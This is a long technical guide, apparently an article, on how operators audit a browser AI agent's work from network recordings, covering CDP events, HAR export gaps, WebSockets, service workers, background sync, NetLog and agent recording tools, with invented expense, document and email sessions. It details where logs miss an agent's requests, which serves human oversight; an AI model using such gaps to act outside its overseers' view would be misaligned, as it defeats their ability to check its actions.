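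The expense number, EXP-2291, is in the response text. An older version of Chromium's HAR writer first builds all the entries without response text. It then fetches each response body and stores it in `content.text`, using base64 for binary data and for text with characters it can't save directly. Chromium developers later changed how the writer receives these bodies but kept that step separate.

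If DevTools can't provide a body, the writer leaves out `content.text` and doesn't record the reason. The network manager never provides a body for a redirect or for a preflight request, the check a browser makes before certain cross-site requests. The 303 response to the invoice upload is a redirect, so it has no text even if the server sent a body. For other responses, the network manager sends the `getResponseBody` command, which fails if the browser has already discarded the body.

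An auditor can sometimes tell from `content.size` that a response body is missing from the export. If the reply to the note has a `content.size` of 21 but no `text`, the server sent a body that the export left out. An empty response normally has a `text` field containing an empty string.

DevTools often requests these bodies only when someone starts the export, which may be long after the agent has finished. By then, the browser may have discarded the reply to the note when it moved from the expense site to the staff portal. The network manager requests that the browser keep up to 250 MiB of response bodies, and it turns on durable messages if Chrome's configuration allows them. DevTools also keeps any body it has fetched, so if someone clicked on one response in the Network panel during the session, the file may include that response's text but not the text of others from the same page.

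### Limits of a manual export

A manual export can include only the requests still in the Network panel. According to Basques and Emelianova, the panel records requests while DevTools is open, but a user can stop recording or clear the list at any time. The HAR file doesn't record either action. If someone stopped recording while the agent attached the invoice, an auditor would see a gap of several seconds, which could equally mean that the agent had paused.

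Opening DevTools late causes a similar gap. Google warns in its Chrome extension documentation, *browser.devtools.network*, that some requests may be missing if the user opens DevTools after the page has loaded, and recommends reloading the page. Reloading works for a developer investigating a slow page, but it doesn't recover the agent's original requests. It sends new ones, with new times and possibly different responses, and can submit a form again if the page came directly from a form submission. An extension that gets its HAR data through this interface also has to request each response body separately.

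Even if DevTools was open from the start, the panel clears earlier requests when the tab moves to a new page, unless the user has ticked "Preserve log". In the expense session, the entry for the note would disappear when the tab moved to the staff portal. An export made at the end could contain the portal page and all its images but not the expense the agent had filed.

The panel also records only the tab for which the user opened DevTools. If the expense site had opened the staff portal in a new tab, the first tab's export wouldn't include the portal's requests. Okta's *capturing web traffic in chrome and edge with net export* describes two solutions. One is a setting that opens DevTools automatically for new tabs and pop-ups. The other is Net-Export, a tool built into Chrome and Edge that records the whole browser's web traffic in a single log.

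For regular audits, an operator can save the CDP events during the session and convert them to a HAR file afterwards with *chrome har*. The HAR file includes response text only if the recorder has already fetched the bodies and added them to the events, and the operator turns on the `includeTextFromResponseBody` option. The operator should also keep the original events, because they contain the request IDs, the user-gesture flag and the reasons for any blocked cookies.

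## A shared document edited over a WebSocket

The agent's next task is to record a decision in a shared document. The document contains one line, "Finance decision: ", and the agent types "Approve £4,200" at the end. Other people may be editing the document too, so the page keeps a WebSocket open to the site's server to send the agent's edits and receive everyone else's. The browser makes no new HTTP request when the agent types.

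A WebSocket connection starts with an HTTP GET request that asks the server to switch protocols, and the server agrees with status 101. After this handshake, either side can send a message at any time. The messages have no method, headers or status code of their own, so much of the evidence an auditor had for the expense form appears only once per connection, in the handshake.

### The events for one edit

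CDP reports the connection through its own set of events, all with the same `requestId`:

1. `webSocketCreated` has the address of the connection and can include what started it, such as a script.
2. `webSocketWillSendHandshakeRequest` has the request headers and the time on both of CDP's clocks.
3. `webSocketHandshakeResponseReceived` has the status code and the response headers.
4. `webSocketFrameSent` has a message from the page, here the agent's edit.
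5. `webSocketFrameReceived` has a message from the server, here its reply to the edit.
6. `webSocketClosed` has only the `requestId` and a time.

An invented event for the edit might look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "Network.webSocketFrameSent",
  "params": {
    "requestId": "4120.63",
    "timestamp": 8853.580,
    "response": {
      "opcode": 1,
      "mask": true,
      "payloadData": "{\"rev\":41,\"at\":18,\"insert\":\"Approve £4,200\"}"
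    }
  }
}
```

The message is in a field called `response` even though the browser sent it. The recorder has to calculate the message's UTC time from the handshake. If the handshake request had a `timestamp` of 8721.180 and a UTC time of 10:05:00, the browser sent the edit 132.4 seconds later, at 10:07:12.4.

The WebSocket protocol lets a sender split a message into several frames. CDP's event names use the word "frame", but each event contains an entire message, according to Chromium's definition file, so the recorder doesn't have to join the pieces. If `opcode` is 1, the message is text and `payloadData` contains it as written. Otherwise, `payloadData` is base64-encoded binary data. Selenium's *Class WebSocketFrame* has the same description for version 153 of CDP.

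Because each event includes the message itself, the recorder doesn't need a second command to fetch it, as it does for a long request body. But the Network domain has no command for retrieving an earlier message, so if the recorder misses the event, it loses the edit.

Chromium's DevTools network manager ignores messages on any WebSocket connection whose creation it didn't record. If someone opens DevTools after the document has loaded, the agent's edit won't appear in the export, even though the connection was still open when the agent typed. A custom recorder could keep messages with an unfamiliar `requestId`, but the message events don't include an address, so the recording might not show which site received them.

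The edit is also harder to link to the agent's action than the expense form was, because message events have no initiator and no user-gesture flag. The editor may send cursor movements and keepalive messages over the same connection, so the auditor has to identify the edit by its content and compare its time with the action log.

WebSocket also has no standard way for the server to accept or reject a message. In this example, the editor numbers its edits, and the server confirms the agent's edit with `{"ack":41}`. Another editor might confirm edits in batches, or not at all. Without a confirmation that the auditor can recognise, the log shows that the browser sent the edit but not that the server added it to the document.

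When one side closes a WebSocket, it can give a numeric code and a reason, but the `webSocketClosed` event includes neither. The event would look the same whether the server disconnected the agent for lacking permission to edit or the agent closed the tab. A separate `webSocketFrameError` event can contain an error message, but only if the browser reports a message error.

### The connection in Chrome's HAR file

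Developers who look for WebSocket messages in the Network panel often expect to find a separate request for each one. As *Debugging WebSocket Connections in Chrome DevTools* explains, the panel has a single entry for the whole connection, with status 101. The HAR file has one entry too. Shortened, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "startedDateTime": "2026-12-01T10:05:00.000Z",
  "time": 420000,
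  "request": {
    "method": "GET",
    "url": "wss://docs.example/live/77"
  },
  "response": { "status": 101 },
  "timings": { "wait": 132460, "receive": 287540 },
  "_resourceType": "websocket",
  "_webSocketMessages": [
    {
      "type": "send",
      "time": 1796119632.400,
      "opcode": 1,
      "data": "{\"rev\":41,\"at\":18,\"insert\":\"Approve £4,200\"}"
    },
    {
      "type": "receive",
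      "time": 1796119632.460,
      "opcode": 1,
      "data": "{\"ack\":41}"
    }
  ]
}
```

According to Chrome for Developers' *New in DevTools 76*, Chrome has exported WebSocket messages in a custom field, `_webSocketMessages`, since version 76. Each message has a `type` of `send`, `receive` or `error`, and a `time` in the same format as CDP's `wallTime`, whereas `startedDateTime` is a date string. The message's `opcode` and `data` come unchanged from the CDP event, except for errors, where Chromium's code sets `opcode` to -1 and puts the error message in `data`.

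A viewer that skips Chrome's custom fields would show one GET request with status 101 and none of the edits, so an auditor using it might conclude that the agent had opened the document without changing it. The standard fields don't show that anything is missing, because DevTools doesn't provide a response body for a WebSocket. `content.text` is therefore absent, and `content.size` doesn't count the messages. Even a program that reads Chrome's field may find nothing in a file from another recorder. Mozilla's *Bug 1575465*, about the lack of WebSocket data in Firefox's HAR files, is still open. Playwright, a browser automation tool, didn't include the field until *feat(har): include WebSocket in .har* (dcrousso, 2026) added it.

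The timings can mislead an auditor as well. In an ordinary entry, `wait` is the time the browser spent waiting for the server's response. For a WebSocket, DevTools moves the response time forward whenever a message arrives or leaves, so `wait` covers the period from the handshake request to the last message. In the example, the server's confirmation was the last message and the connection closed at 10:12:00:

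- `wait`: 10:05:00.000 to 10:07:12.460, or 132,460 ms
- `receive`: 10:07:12.460 to 10:12:00.000, or 287,540 ms

The server confirmed the edit in 60 ms, which the auditor can calculate only from the timestamps of the edit message and its confirmation.

To find out which login the agent used, the auditor should look for a `Cookie` header in the handshake rather than rely on the entry's `cookies` list. Chromium's exporter fills that list from the ExtraInfo events, but the DevTools code for WebSockets doesn't appear to add those events to the entry. Some editors instead send a token in the first message, and Chrome doesn't remove it even from a sanitised export.

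### Edits that the log contains but an auditor can't read

The edit in the example is easy to read because the editor sends a whole phrase as JSON. If it sent each character as the agent typed it, the same text would take 14 messages, and a search for "Approve" would find none of them. The auditor would have to reassemble the characters in order, allowing for any the agent deleted.

A binary format makes searching harder still. In UTF-8, "Approve £4,200" takes up 15 bytes, and its base64 form is:

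`QXBwcm92ZSDCozQsMjAw`

Suppose the editor puts one byte with the value 2 before the text, to mark it as an insertion. The payload is then:

`AkFwcHJvdmUgwqM0LDIwMA==`

Base64 encodes bytes in groups of three, so the extra byte shifts all the groups. An auditor who searched the HAR file for the phrase, or for its original base64 form, would find neither. Decoding each binary message before searching solves the problem in this simple case.

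An auditor can't read the edits directly from the capture if the editor's script compresses or encrypts them before sending. The browser undoes any compression it agreed with the server during the handshake, but it treats data compressed by the page's own script as ordinary binary data. Even if CDP recorded every byte of the agent's edit, the auditor would still need the editor's own decoder, plus the key if the edit was encrypted.

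The decoder is often in the JavaScript that the page downloaded, so an operator should save those response bodies along with the messages, because later versions of the site may use a different format. The operator should also test an editor before relying on its log, by having the agent type a known phrase into a blank document and trying to recover the phrase from the recorded messages.

Even a decoded edit may be hard to interpret without the rest of the document. The message in the example inserts text at position 18, which is the end of "Finance decision: ". If the recorder missed the response or message that delivered the original line, the auditor would know what the agent typed but not which line it was added to. A colleague could also later insert "Do not " at the same position, changing the line to "Finance decision: Do not Approve £4,200". The agent's browser would receive that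 edit as a message, so if the recorder saved only sent messages, the auditor couldn't explain why the document now meant the opposite of what the agent wrote.

Even if nobody can decode the messages, they show when the browser sent data, to which server and how much. A 40-byte message can't contain the text of a ten-page contract, for example. But to find out what the agent wrote, the auditor would probably have to ask the site for the document's revision history.

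### Server-sent events, WebTransport, Direct Sockets and WebRTC

A site can also exchange data with its server, or with another user's browser, without using WebSocket. The Network domain covers these channels unevenly:

| Channel | What CDP reports | Separate message field in Chrome's HAR? |
|---|---|---|
| WebSocket | Handshake, messages in both directions, closing | Yes, `_webSocketMessages` |
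| Server-sent events | The HTTP request and, if the page uses `EventSource`, each message received | No |
| WebTransport | Creation, connection and closing, without the data | No |
| Direct Sockets | Opening and closing, plus the data if the recorder asks for it | No |
| WebRTC data channels | Nothing in the Network domain | No |

The list of network events that Selenium publishes for version 153 is consistent with this table.

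Server-sent events are messages that a server sends to a page over one long HTTP response. A document editor could deliver other people's changes this way and send the agent's own changes as ordinary POST requests. The auditor would then find "Approve £4,200" in a request body, and the colleague's "Do not " in an `eventSourceMessageReceived` event, which contains the message's type, ID and text.

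CDP generates this event only if the page uses `EventSource`, the browser's built-in interface for such streams. If the page's script reads the stream with `fetch` instead, Chromium's DevTools receives only the raw bytes and has to separate the messages itself. A custom recorder would have to collect the bytes with `streamResourceContent` as they arrive, then separate the messages in the same way. Waiting for the complete response body is risky because the stream may stay open for as long as the document does. For the same reason, a HAR file exported while the agent is still working may lack the stream's text.

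WebTransport is a newer alternative to WebSocket that can carry several streams of data over one connection. CDP's three events for it are `webTransportCreated`, `webTransportConnectionEstablished` and `webTransportClosed`. They would show that the editor connected to its server and for how long, but not the edit itself, and no setting in the Network domain adds it. The events have a monotonic timestamp but no UTC time, so the recorder has to calculate UTC time from an event that has both, such as a `requestWillBeSent` from the same session. DevTools sets the connection's UTC time to 0 and uses a placeholder for its end time until the connection closes. Comments in Chromium's code describe these timings as dummy data that developers still need to replace.

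Direct Sockets let a web application open raw TCP or UDP connections. They are meant for Isolated Web Apps, which users install as signed packages, so an agent on ordinary websites is unlikely to encounter them. Chromium's *Devtools protocol for DirectSocket #2* added the data that an application sends over TCP, and the protocol now has events for data sent and received over both TCP and UDP. A recorder has to enable these events with `reportDirectSocketTraffic` in `Network.enable`. DevTools does this automatically, but its HAR exporter has no field for the data.

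Most video calls in a browser use WebRTC, whose data channels can also carry text or files directly between two users' browsers. If the document editor used one to share edits, the agent could send "Approve £4,200" to a colleague without producing a network event for the edit. Chromium's definition file mentions WebRTC only in settings that simulate a poor connection, for example by dropping packets. Chrome for Developers' *New Autofill panel* describes the corresponding DevTools feature, which can slow WebRTC traffic but doesn't record its contents. Selenium's list of the protocol's domains for version 151 doesn't include a separate one for WebRTC either.

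The two browsers usually have to exchange connection details through the site's server first, often over HTTP or a WebSocket. An auditor may therefore find evidence that the editor set up a direct connection, which is a reason to suspect that the log is missing edits. To recover them, the auditor would need a record from the editor itself or from the colleague's copy of the document.

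## A mail page with a service worker, a second tab and a late request

The agent now has to accept a supplier's quote by email. It writes "We accept your quote of £4,200" in a mail application and clicks Send, but the browser has just lost its internet connection. The agent software can still control the browser, and the mail application has a service worker, so the session continues:

1. At 11:00:00, the service worker puts the email in a queue and returns a success response to the page, which displays "Sent".
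2. At 11:00:40, the agent clicks a link to the quote, which opens in a new tab. The browser is still offline, but the quote appears because the service worker has a stored copy.
3. At 11:01:30, the agent closes the mail tab.
4. At 11:03:00, the connection returns and the service worker sends the email.

A recorder attached only to the mail tab would capture a request containing the email and a response that looked successful, but it would not capture the network traffic that actually sent the email out of the browser.

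### One email, three POST requests

Once a site has installed a service worker, the browser can pass requests from the site's pages to the worker before they reach the network. The worker can forward a request, answer it with a stored response, or create a new one. The worker doesn't belong to any one tab. According to W3C's *Service Workers Nightly*, a draft specification, the browser can start a worker without an attached page and stop it at nearly any time.

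The page and the worker are separate CDP targets, and each reports its own requests:

| Time | Request | Target that reports it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | `POST /api/send` from the page | Mail tab | 202, created by the service worker |
| 11:00:00 | `POST /api/send` from the worker | Service worker | Failed, no connection |
| 11:00:40 | `GET /quotes/88` from the new tab | Quote tab | 200, from the worker's stored copy |
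| 11:03:00 | `POST /api/send` from the worker | Service worker | 201, from the mail server |

Only the last request reached the server. An auditor who counted POST requests might conclude that the agent had sent three emails.

The same duplication occurs when the browser is online. Playwright's *Service Workers* describes a worker that forwards every request. When the page fetches `data.json`, Playwright reports two requests, one belonging to the page's frame and one to the worker. Only the worker's request could have reached the external network.

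CDP has no dedicated field that connects the page's request to the worker's, so the auditor has to match them by address, content and time. The `loaderId` field normally identifies the page load, but it is empty for events from a worker. The recorder should also save each event's session ID, which shows which target the event came from. Chrome's HAR export doesn't include the `loaderId` or the session ID.

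The worker's request normally carries the agent's session cookie. The page's request stopped at the worker, so the browser's network stack had no raw headers to report for it.

### A stored response that looks like contact with the server

As with the disk cache, a viewer that skips Chrome's custom fields shows the quote as a normal 200 response. The stored copy could be several days old, so the agent might have seen £4,200 after the supplier raised the price to £4,600.

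Chrome records where the response came from in these fields:

| CDP field | Field in Chrome's HAR file | Value for the quote |
|---|---|---|
| `fromServiceWorker` | `_fetchedViaServiceWorker` | `true` |
| `serviceWorkerResponseSource` | `_serviceWorkerResponseSource` | `cache-storage` |
| `cacheStorageCacheName` | `_responseCacheStorageCacheName` | `quotes-v3` |
| `responseTime` | None | 28 November 2026 |
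| `workerStart` | `_workerStart` | 3 ms |
| `workerReady` | `_workerReady` | 21 ms |
| `workerFetchStart` | `_workerFetchStart` | 22 ms |
| `workerRespondWithSettled` | `_workerRespondWithSettled` | 30 ms |

`fromServiceWorker` shows only that the response came through the worker. To find out whether the worker contacted the server, the auditor needs `serviceWorkerResponseSource`, which has four possible values:

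- `cache-storage` means that the response came from Cache Storage, where a site's scripts can keep responses under names they choose, here `quotes-v3`.
- `http-cache` means that the worker made a request but the browser answered it from its ordinary cache.
- `network` means that the response came from the network. The worker's own request should confirm this.
- `fallback-code` probably covers responses that the worker created itself, such as the 202 for the email.

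The last value does not prove that nothing reached the server. According to Chromium's *Add response source field in FetchAPIResponse*, the browser sets a source for responses that come directly from a fetch or from Cache Storage, and leaves it unspecified otherwise. A worker could therefore receive a reply from the server, copy the text into a new response and lose the original source. The auditor would have to check the worker's requests to rule this out.

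Chromium's definition file describes `responseTime` as the time the returned response was generated, so for a stored copy it can be much earlier than the request. Chromium's HAR exporter leaves this field out, but an auditor with only the HAR file can look for a `Date` header in the response, which will be there only if the server sent one and the worker kept it. The `_fromCache` field doesn't help, because it doesn't cover Cache Storage.

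The worker timings are in milliseconds from the start of the request. In the example, the browser took 18 ms to start the worker (21 − 3), and the worker took 8 ms to provide the quote (30 − 22). A time that short suggests a stored copy, but a nearby server could also answer in 8 ms.

A site can also give the browser fixed routing rules, which can send a request straight to the network or a cache without running the worker's code. In that case, `_serviceWorkerRouterMatchedSourceType` contains the source the rule specified, and `_serviceWorkerRouterActualSourceType` contains the source the browser used. The two can differ, for example when a rule races the network against the cache.

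### Attaching to tabs, frames and workers

Zorčec (2021), in *Debugger, target, autoAttach questions*, asked the CDP discussion group how to attach to new tabs early enough to capture all their requests. Andrey Kosyakov, a DevTools engineer, replied that in Chrome a target is either a single worker or a set of frames that share a renderer process. An embedded frame is a separate target only if it runs in a different process from its parent page, as frames from other sites normally do. If the mail application showed a payment form in such a frame, a recorder attached only to the page would miss whatever the agent submitted there.

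A recorder can reach these targets with the command `Target.setAutoAttach`. When the recorder sends it to a tab, the browser attaches the recorder to related frames and workers, including existing ones, but not to new tabs or pop-ups that the page opens. To cover those, the recorder has to send the command to the browser target, which handles commands that apply to the whole browser.

Kosyakov also recommended the `waitForDebuggerOnStart` setting, which pauses each new target when the browser attaches the recorder to it. The recorder can then send `Network.enable` before the target makes any requests. The recorder must also send `setAutoAttach` again to each tab, because the first command doesn't cover that tab's frames and workers.

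The recorder's setup determines how much of the session it captures:

| Recorder | The click on Send | The quote | The email leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached to the mail tab only | Yes | No | No |
| Attached to the mail tab, with automatic attachment | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Attached to the browser target from the start, with automatic attachment and pausing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but attached at 11:02 | No | No | Yes |

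If the recorder attached to the worker automatically through the mail tab, it would capture the worker's failed attempt at 11:00. But that connection depends on the tab, so it would probably end when the agent closed the tab at 11:01:30. A recorder that attached at 11:02 could list the quote tab as open but couldn't recover the request that loaded it. Its log would also contain no evidence that the email sent at 11:03 came from a click three minutes earlier.

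An agent that runs as a browser extension can't attach to the browser target, so it can't use the most complete setup. An example from Chrome for Developers shows how an extension can automatically attach to frames in other processes. Its filter includes only frames, so a recorder that copied it unchanged would miss the service worker. The example also doesn't pause new targets, so a frame could send requests before the recorder was ready.

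The recorder should also save information about the targets. With `Target.setDiscoverTargets`, it receives an event whenever a target appears, changes, crashes or closes, even if it never attaches to that target. An auditor can compare these events with the network log to find tabs or workers that the recorder missed. According to Chromium's definition of the Target domain, a tab's information can include an `openerId`, which here would show that the mail tab opened the quote tab.

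### Background sync

The worker could send the email after the mail tab had closed because it had registered a background sync, which asks the browser to run the worker when there is a connection. Archibald's *Introducing Background Sync* describes a similar design in which the page puts messages in an "outbox" in the browser's storage and the worker sends them later. It lists emails, document updates, settings changes and photo uploads as possible uses. Background sync needs no permission from the user, but a site can register a sync only while it has a page open.

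One sync can cover several actions. If the agent clicked Send on five emails while offline and the site used the same tag (a name for the sync) each time, the browser would run a single sync when the connection returned. The worker might then send all five within a second, so the auditor would have to match them to the agent's clicks by their content.

The browser can also send the email in a later session. Chromium's sync manager saves registrations to storage, reads them when the browser starts, and runs any that are ready. If the operator shut down the browser at 11:02, it could send the email the next day, during an unrelated task with the same profile. If the operator deleted the profile instead, the email would probably never be sent, although the last screenshot showed "Sent".

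The browser tries again if a sync fails. An older version of Chromium's settings allows three attempts, with a delay of five minutes before the second and 15 minutes before the third. If the attempt at 11:03 failed immediately, the others would follow at about 11:08 and 11:23, so a recorder would have to run for more than 20 minutes after the agent finished to capture them all. If the server accepted the email but its reply got lost, the next attempt could send the email again. The log would then contain two identical POST requests from the worker for one click by the agent.

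CDP's BackgroundService domain can help fill these gaps. If the recorder turns it on, the browser reports when a site registers a sync and when the browser starts one. Each report includes the time, the site, the worker's ID and the tag. Reports of a sync starting also show whether it is the last attempt. An auditor could use these reports to connect the registration at 11:00 to the email at 11:03. Chromium's definition of the domain has no field for request bodies, so BackgroundService can't replace the worker's network events.

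The browser can keep such a record without a recorder attached. Basques and Emelianova's *Debug background services* says DevTools can log sync events for three days, even while it is closed, once someone has started recording. A recorder that connects later can request the stored events.

Before relying on this, operators should test it by having the agent send an email while the service worker is offline. CDP can simulate a lost connection, but the simulation has to cover the worker as well as the page. Chromium's sync manager holds back a worker's syncs until every DevTools session has stopped simulating an offline connection for that worker.

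### Requests before a page opens and as it closes

A page can also send data as it closes, without a service worker. A script can call `sendBeacon`, which sends a small POST request without waiting for the response, or `fetch` with the `keepalive` option, which lets the request continue after the page has closed. Sites often use these for analytics, but the mail application could use one to save a draft.

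In CDP, a beacon normally has the resource type `Ping`, while a keep-alive fetch looks like any other fetch. If the recorder loses its connection to the tab before the response arrives, the log will contain the request without a response, even if the request succeeded.

Browsers can also request a page before the agent opens it. A site can ask Chrome to prefetch a page (download it in advance) or prerender it (load the whole page in a hidden renderer). The mail application might prerender the quote as soon as the agent opened the supplier's message. The log would then contain a request for the quote even if the agent never clicked the link.

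If the agent did click, the browser could have sent the request to the server several seconds earlier, and an auditor who searched only after the click would miss it. Such a request normally has the resource type `Prefetch` or a `Sec-Purpose` header, and a prerendered page can appear as a target with the subtype `prerender`. CDP also has a `fromPrefetchCache` field for responses that the browser had already downloaded, but Chrome's HAR exporter omits it.

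### Bypassing the service worker

An operator can avoid much of this complexity with the CDP command `Network.setBypassServiceWorker`, which makes the browser bypass the worker and send the page's requests to the network. The log then has one request instead of two, and a copy stored in Cache Storage can't be mistaken for a server response.

However, the bypass changes the session. With no connection, the page's POST would fail, and the mail application might display an error instead of "Sent". The agent might try again, save a draft or give up. The quote wouldn't open either. The log would be easier to read, but it would record a session that the agent's ordinary users would never have had. Playwright has a setting that blocks service workers during tests, and its documentation warns that a page that uses one might behave differently without it.

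The bypass may not prevent late requests. It applies to requests from the page, so if the page itself saves the email and registers the sync, as in Archibald's design, the worker could still send the email later. An operator who bypassed the worker and stopped recording its requests would then miss the only request that reached the server.

Bypassing the service worker is reasonable in a test of whether an agent can fill in a form correctly. For an audit of an agent's real work, the operator should leave the worker on and record both the page and the worker.

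### NetLog and traffic outside the page

The browser itself may also send requests, for example to check for updates or synchronise settings. Extensions can send requests from their own background scripts, which are separate targets from the page and its workers. If the agent is an extension, it may send screenshots or page text to an AI provider this way. A log of the mail tab wouldn't show that the agent had shared the supplier's quote with another company.

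Chrome's NetLog covers more of this traffic. Roman and Menke, in *NetLog*, describe it as a logging system for Chrome's network stack that sends events from all browser profiles through a single stream. An operator can use it without attaching to any target, so it would probably include the email at 11:03 even if the CDP recorder had missed the service worker. It could also show that the browser hadn't connected to the mail server when the agent opened the quote.

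NetLog contains details that a HAR file lacks, such as failed connection attempts, proxy changes, disk cache reads, and delays caused by extensions. But it is a poor record of what the agent sent, because it normally omits the bodies of POST requests. The auditor might learn that the worker had contacted the mail server but not what the email said. NetLog can optionally capture the bytes that pass through each connection, including decrypted ones, but the auditor would then have to reconstruct the request from them.

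The usual way to make a NetLog file is through Chrome's Net-Export page. According to Chromium's *How to capture a NetLog dump*, logging stops if someone closes that page, so an agent that closed unneeded tabs could end the recording by accident. An operator can avoid this by starting Chrome with the `--log-net-log` option, which also captures traffic from before the first page opens. If the operator limits the log's size, Chrome overwrites the oldest events once the log is full.

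Roman and Menke warn against using NetLog as the basis for any feature that needs reliable network information, because Chrome's developers change its events freely. NetLog is safer as a check on the CDP recording, for instance to look for connections to servers missing from the HAR file.

The level of detail also affects who can safely see the file. According to Google's *Troubleshoot Chrome network issues*, Chrome removes private information by default, but the option to include raw bytes also includes cookies and credentials. An older edition of Chromium's *NetLog* documentation gave the goal of making default logs safe to share publicly. The edition for version 139 gives that goal only for a more heavily redacted mode, so a default log may not be safe to publish.

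NetLog still covers only traffic that goes through Chromium's network code. *Capture Network Logs from Edge and Chrome* (2020) gives the example of desktop applications built with Electron, which combines Chromium with the JavaScript runtime Node.js. NetLog captures these applications' web requests from Chromium but not from Node.js. An agent's desktop application could be split the same way.

Many agents can also run scripts or call online services directly. If this agent had sent "We accept your quote of £4,200" from a Python script instead of the mail page, the email would appear in neither the CDP events nor NetLog. The operator would need the script's own log, the mail provider's records or a network proxy that covered the whole computer.

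## How agent tools and hosted browsers record the network

Most operators use the recorder that comes with the software driving the browser, so the recorder's defaults largely determine what the HAR file contains.

Playwright records a HAR file when the operator sets the `recordHar` option for a browser context, an isolated session with its own cookies and cache. According to Playwright's *Browser* reference, the file covers all pages in the context. Pop-ups belong to the same context as the page that opened them, as Playwright's *BrowserContext* explains, so a recording of the mail session should include the tab with the supplier's quote. Since version 1.60, operators can start and stop a recording within an existing context, using the `startHar` and `stopHar` methods in Playwright's *Tracing*. Version 1.57 began reporting service workers' requests, in Chromium only, and version 1.61 added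 WebSockets to HAR files, according to Playwright's *Release notes*.

Browser Use, a Python library for building browser agents, has a `record_har_path` setting with the same content options as Playwright's. The setting appears to date from the library's 0.x versions, and version 1.0 dropped some older options. Most of the dropped options now cause an error before a browser starts, but Browser Use ignores a few and only logs a warning, so operators should check after upgrading that the agent still produces a HAR file.

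An AI agent can also control a browser through agent-browser, a command-line tool. The tool's *Network* documentation describes separate commands for starting and stopping a HAR recording.

Cloudflare Browser Run runs hosted browsers on Cloudflare's servers. Cloudflare's *Session recording* describes a beta feature that the operator has to turn on when starting the session, because it can't be added when reconnecting later. After the session closes, the operator can download a HAR file for each tab.

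Chrome DevTools MCP is a program that gives AI agents access to Chrome's developer tools, including the list of network requests. An agent that looks up a few requests while it works doesn't leave an auditor a continuous log. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the operator adds `recording=true` to the address that Chrome DevTools MCP uses to reach the hosted browser, and Cloudflare makes the recording. With a local browser, the operator can attach a separate CDP recorder.

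In the table, a dash means that the recorder's documentation doesn't specify the behaviour.

| | Playwright | Browser Use | agent-browser | Cloudflare, including with Chrome DevTools MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does recording start? | `recordHar` for a new context, or `startHar` | `record_har_path` | `network har start` | `recording` option at the start of the session |
| Which tabs does it cover? | All in the context | – | – | Each tab, in a separate file |
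| Service workers? | Yes, in Chromium since 1.57 | – | – | – |
| WebSockets? | Yes, since 1.61 | – | – | – |
| Which bodies does it keep by default? | All it can get; no stated size limit | Embedded in the file; no stated size limit | POST data, and text responses up to 2 MB each | Available payloads; no stated size limit |
| When is the file ready? | When the context closes, or at `stopHar` | – | At `network har stop` | After the session closes |
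| What does it redact by default? | – | – | Nothing; the file includes cookies | Nothing stated for network data |

An operator can fill in the dashes with a short test. The agent opens a link in a new tab, sends a message through a site with a service worker, and types a known phrase into an editor that uses a WebSocket. The operator then checks whether the HAR file recorded all three.

### Old versions, filters and requests outside the browser

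The version of a recorder can matter as much as the choice of recorder. For example, *Software Testing at the Network Layer* used Playwright 1.49 for captures made in February 2026, although that version lacks both of the newer additions. An operator using it with default settings would miss the service worker's request that sent the email and the agent's edits to the shared document. An agent product can depend on an old version of Playwright without its users knowing, so the operator should save the version number with each log.

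Bugs can also leave requests out of a recording. A changelog published with a copy of agent-browser's code lists a fix for HAR recordings that missed API requests.

Playwright's times also differ from those in Chrome's own export. In the review of dcrousso's WebSocket change, another developer noted that Playwright calculates an entry's start time itself when it creates the entry. So if Playwright and the browser run on different computers, the start time comes from Playwright's clock and includes any delay between them. For WebSocket messages, Playwright uses the browser's times in Chromium and WebKit, but its own clock in Firefox.

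Filters make files smaller, but they can remove the request that an auditor needs. Pydoll's *HAR network recording*, the documentation for another Python automation library, describes recording one tab and keeping only requests that scripts make with `fetch` or the older XHR interface. It calls this the usual way to capture a page's API traffic. In the expense session, this filter would keep the note but drop the invoice upload, because the browser treats submitting an ordinary HTML form as a page load. Playwright's `minimal` mode has a similar problem because it keeps what a program needs to replay the responses but leaves out cookies, timings and sizes.

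Other settings change the traffic itself. By default, Browser Use loads several extensions, including the ad blocker uBlock Origin and ClearURLs, which removes tracking parameters from addresses. An extension might therefore block the third request in the "Saved" example, to the analytics company, before it leaves the browser. An auditor who compared the log with one from an employee's browser could mistake the difference for missing entries.

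An experimental agent-browser feature called saved flows can send requests outside the browser. The agent does a task once, and agent-browser saves the requests behind it. On later runs, it first tries to send those requests directly over HTTP, using cookies from the live session. If that fails, it tries sending them from within the page, and if that also fails, it repeats the original clicks and keystrokes. The direct requests would probably be missing from a log built from browser events, even though the server would treat them as coming from the same logged-in user.

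To create a flow, the operator starts the browser in a capture mode that links each command to the requests it caused. The mode keeps failed commands, because a failed click may still have sent a request. A saved flow is a poor substitute for a HAR file because it mainly keeps JSON responses from the site itself, omits cookies and login headers, and drops any request that contained a value the agent typed into a password field. The operator also can't record a HAR file while the capture mode is on.

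### Losing the file in a crash

Playwright's `recordHar` saves the HAR file only when the browser context closes, so a crash may leave the operator with no record of the session. Suppose the agent files the expense at 10:00 and edits the shared document at 10:07, then the computer runs out of memory at 10:11 and the agent software crashes. The operator may have no HAR file at all, even though the company's server still has the expense.

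An ordinary shutdown can also leave a HAR file incomplete. Playwright's documentation compares closing the browser to force-quitting it, and recommends closing each context first so that HAR files are complete. An error handler that closes only the browser could damage or lose the logs of sessions in which something went wrong.

Shorter recordings limit the loss. If the operator had called `stopHar` at 10:05 and then started a second recording, the crash would have destroyed only the record of the document edit. But Playwright allows only one HAR recording at a time in each context, so any request made between the two recordings would be missing. A WebSocket that the page opened during the first recording might also be missing from the second. The best time to switch is after the agent finishes one task and before it opens the page for the next.

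Another option is a Playwright trace, a file that records the agent's browser actions and can also include network activity. Since version 1.59, Playwright can write the trace to disk in real time instead of packing it into a zip file at the end. The documentation describes this as a way to watch tests as they run, not to recover from crashes, so an operator should kill the process during a trial session and check how much of the trace survives. Writing raw CDP events to disk as they arrive gives similar protection with any tool that lets a recorder attach.

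In agent-browser, a background process called a daemon holds the recording. If the daemon restarts, for example after an idle shutdown, the stop command fails with the error `no_har_recording`. An agent that waited an hour for a manager to approve the expense might lose the record of everything it did before the wait. A failed export is less serious because agent-browser keeps the captured requests, so the operator can fix the full disk or wrong file path and try again.

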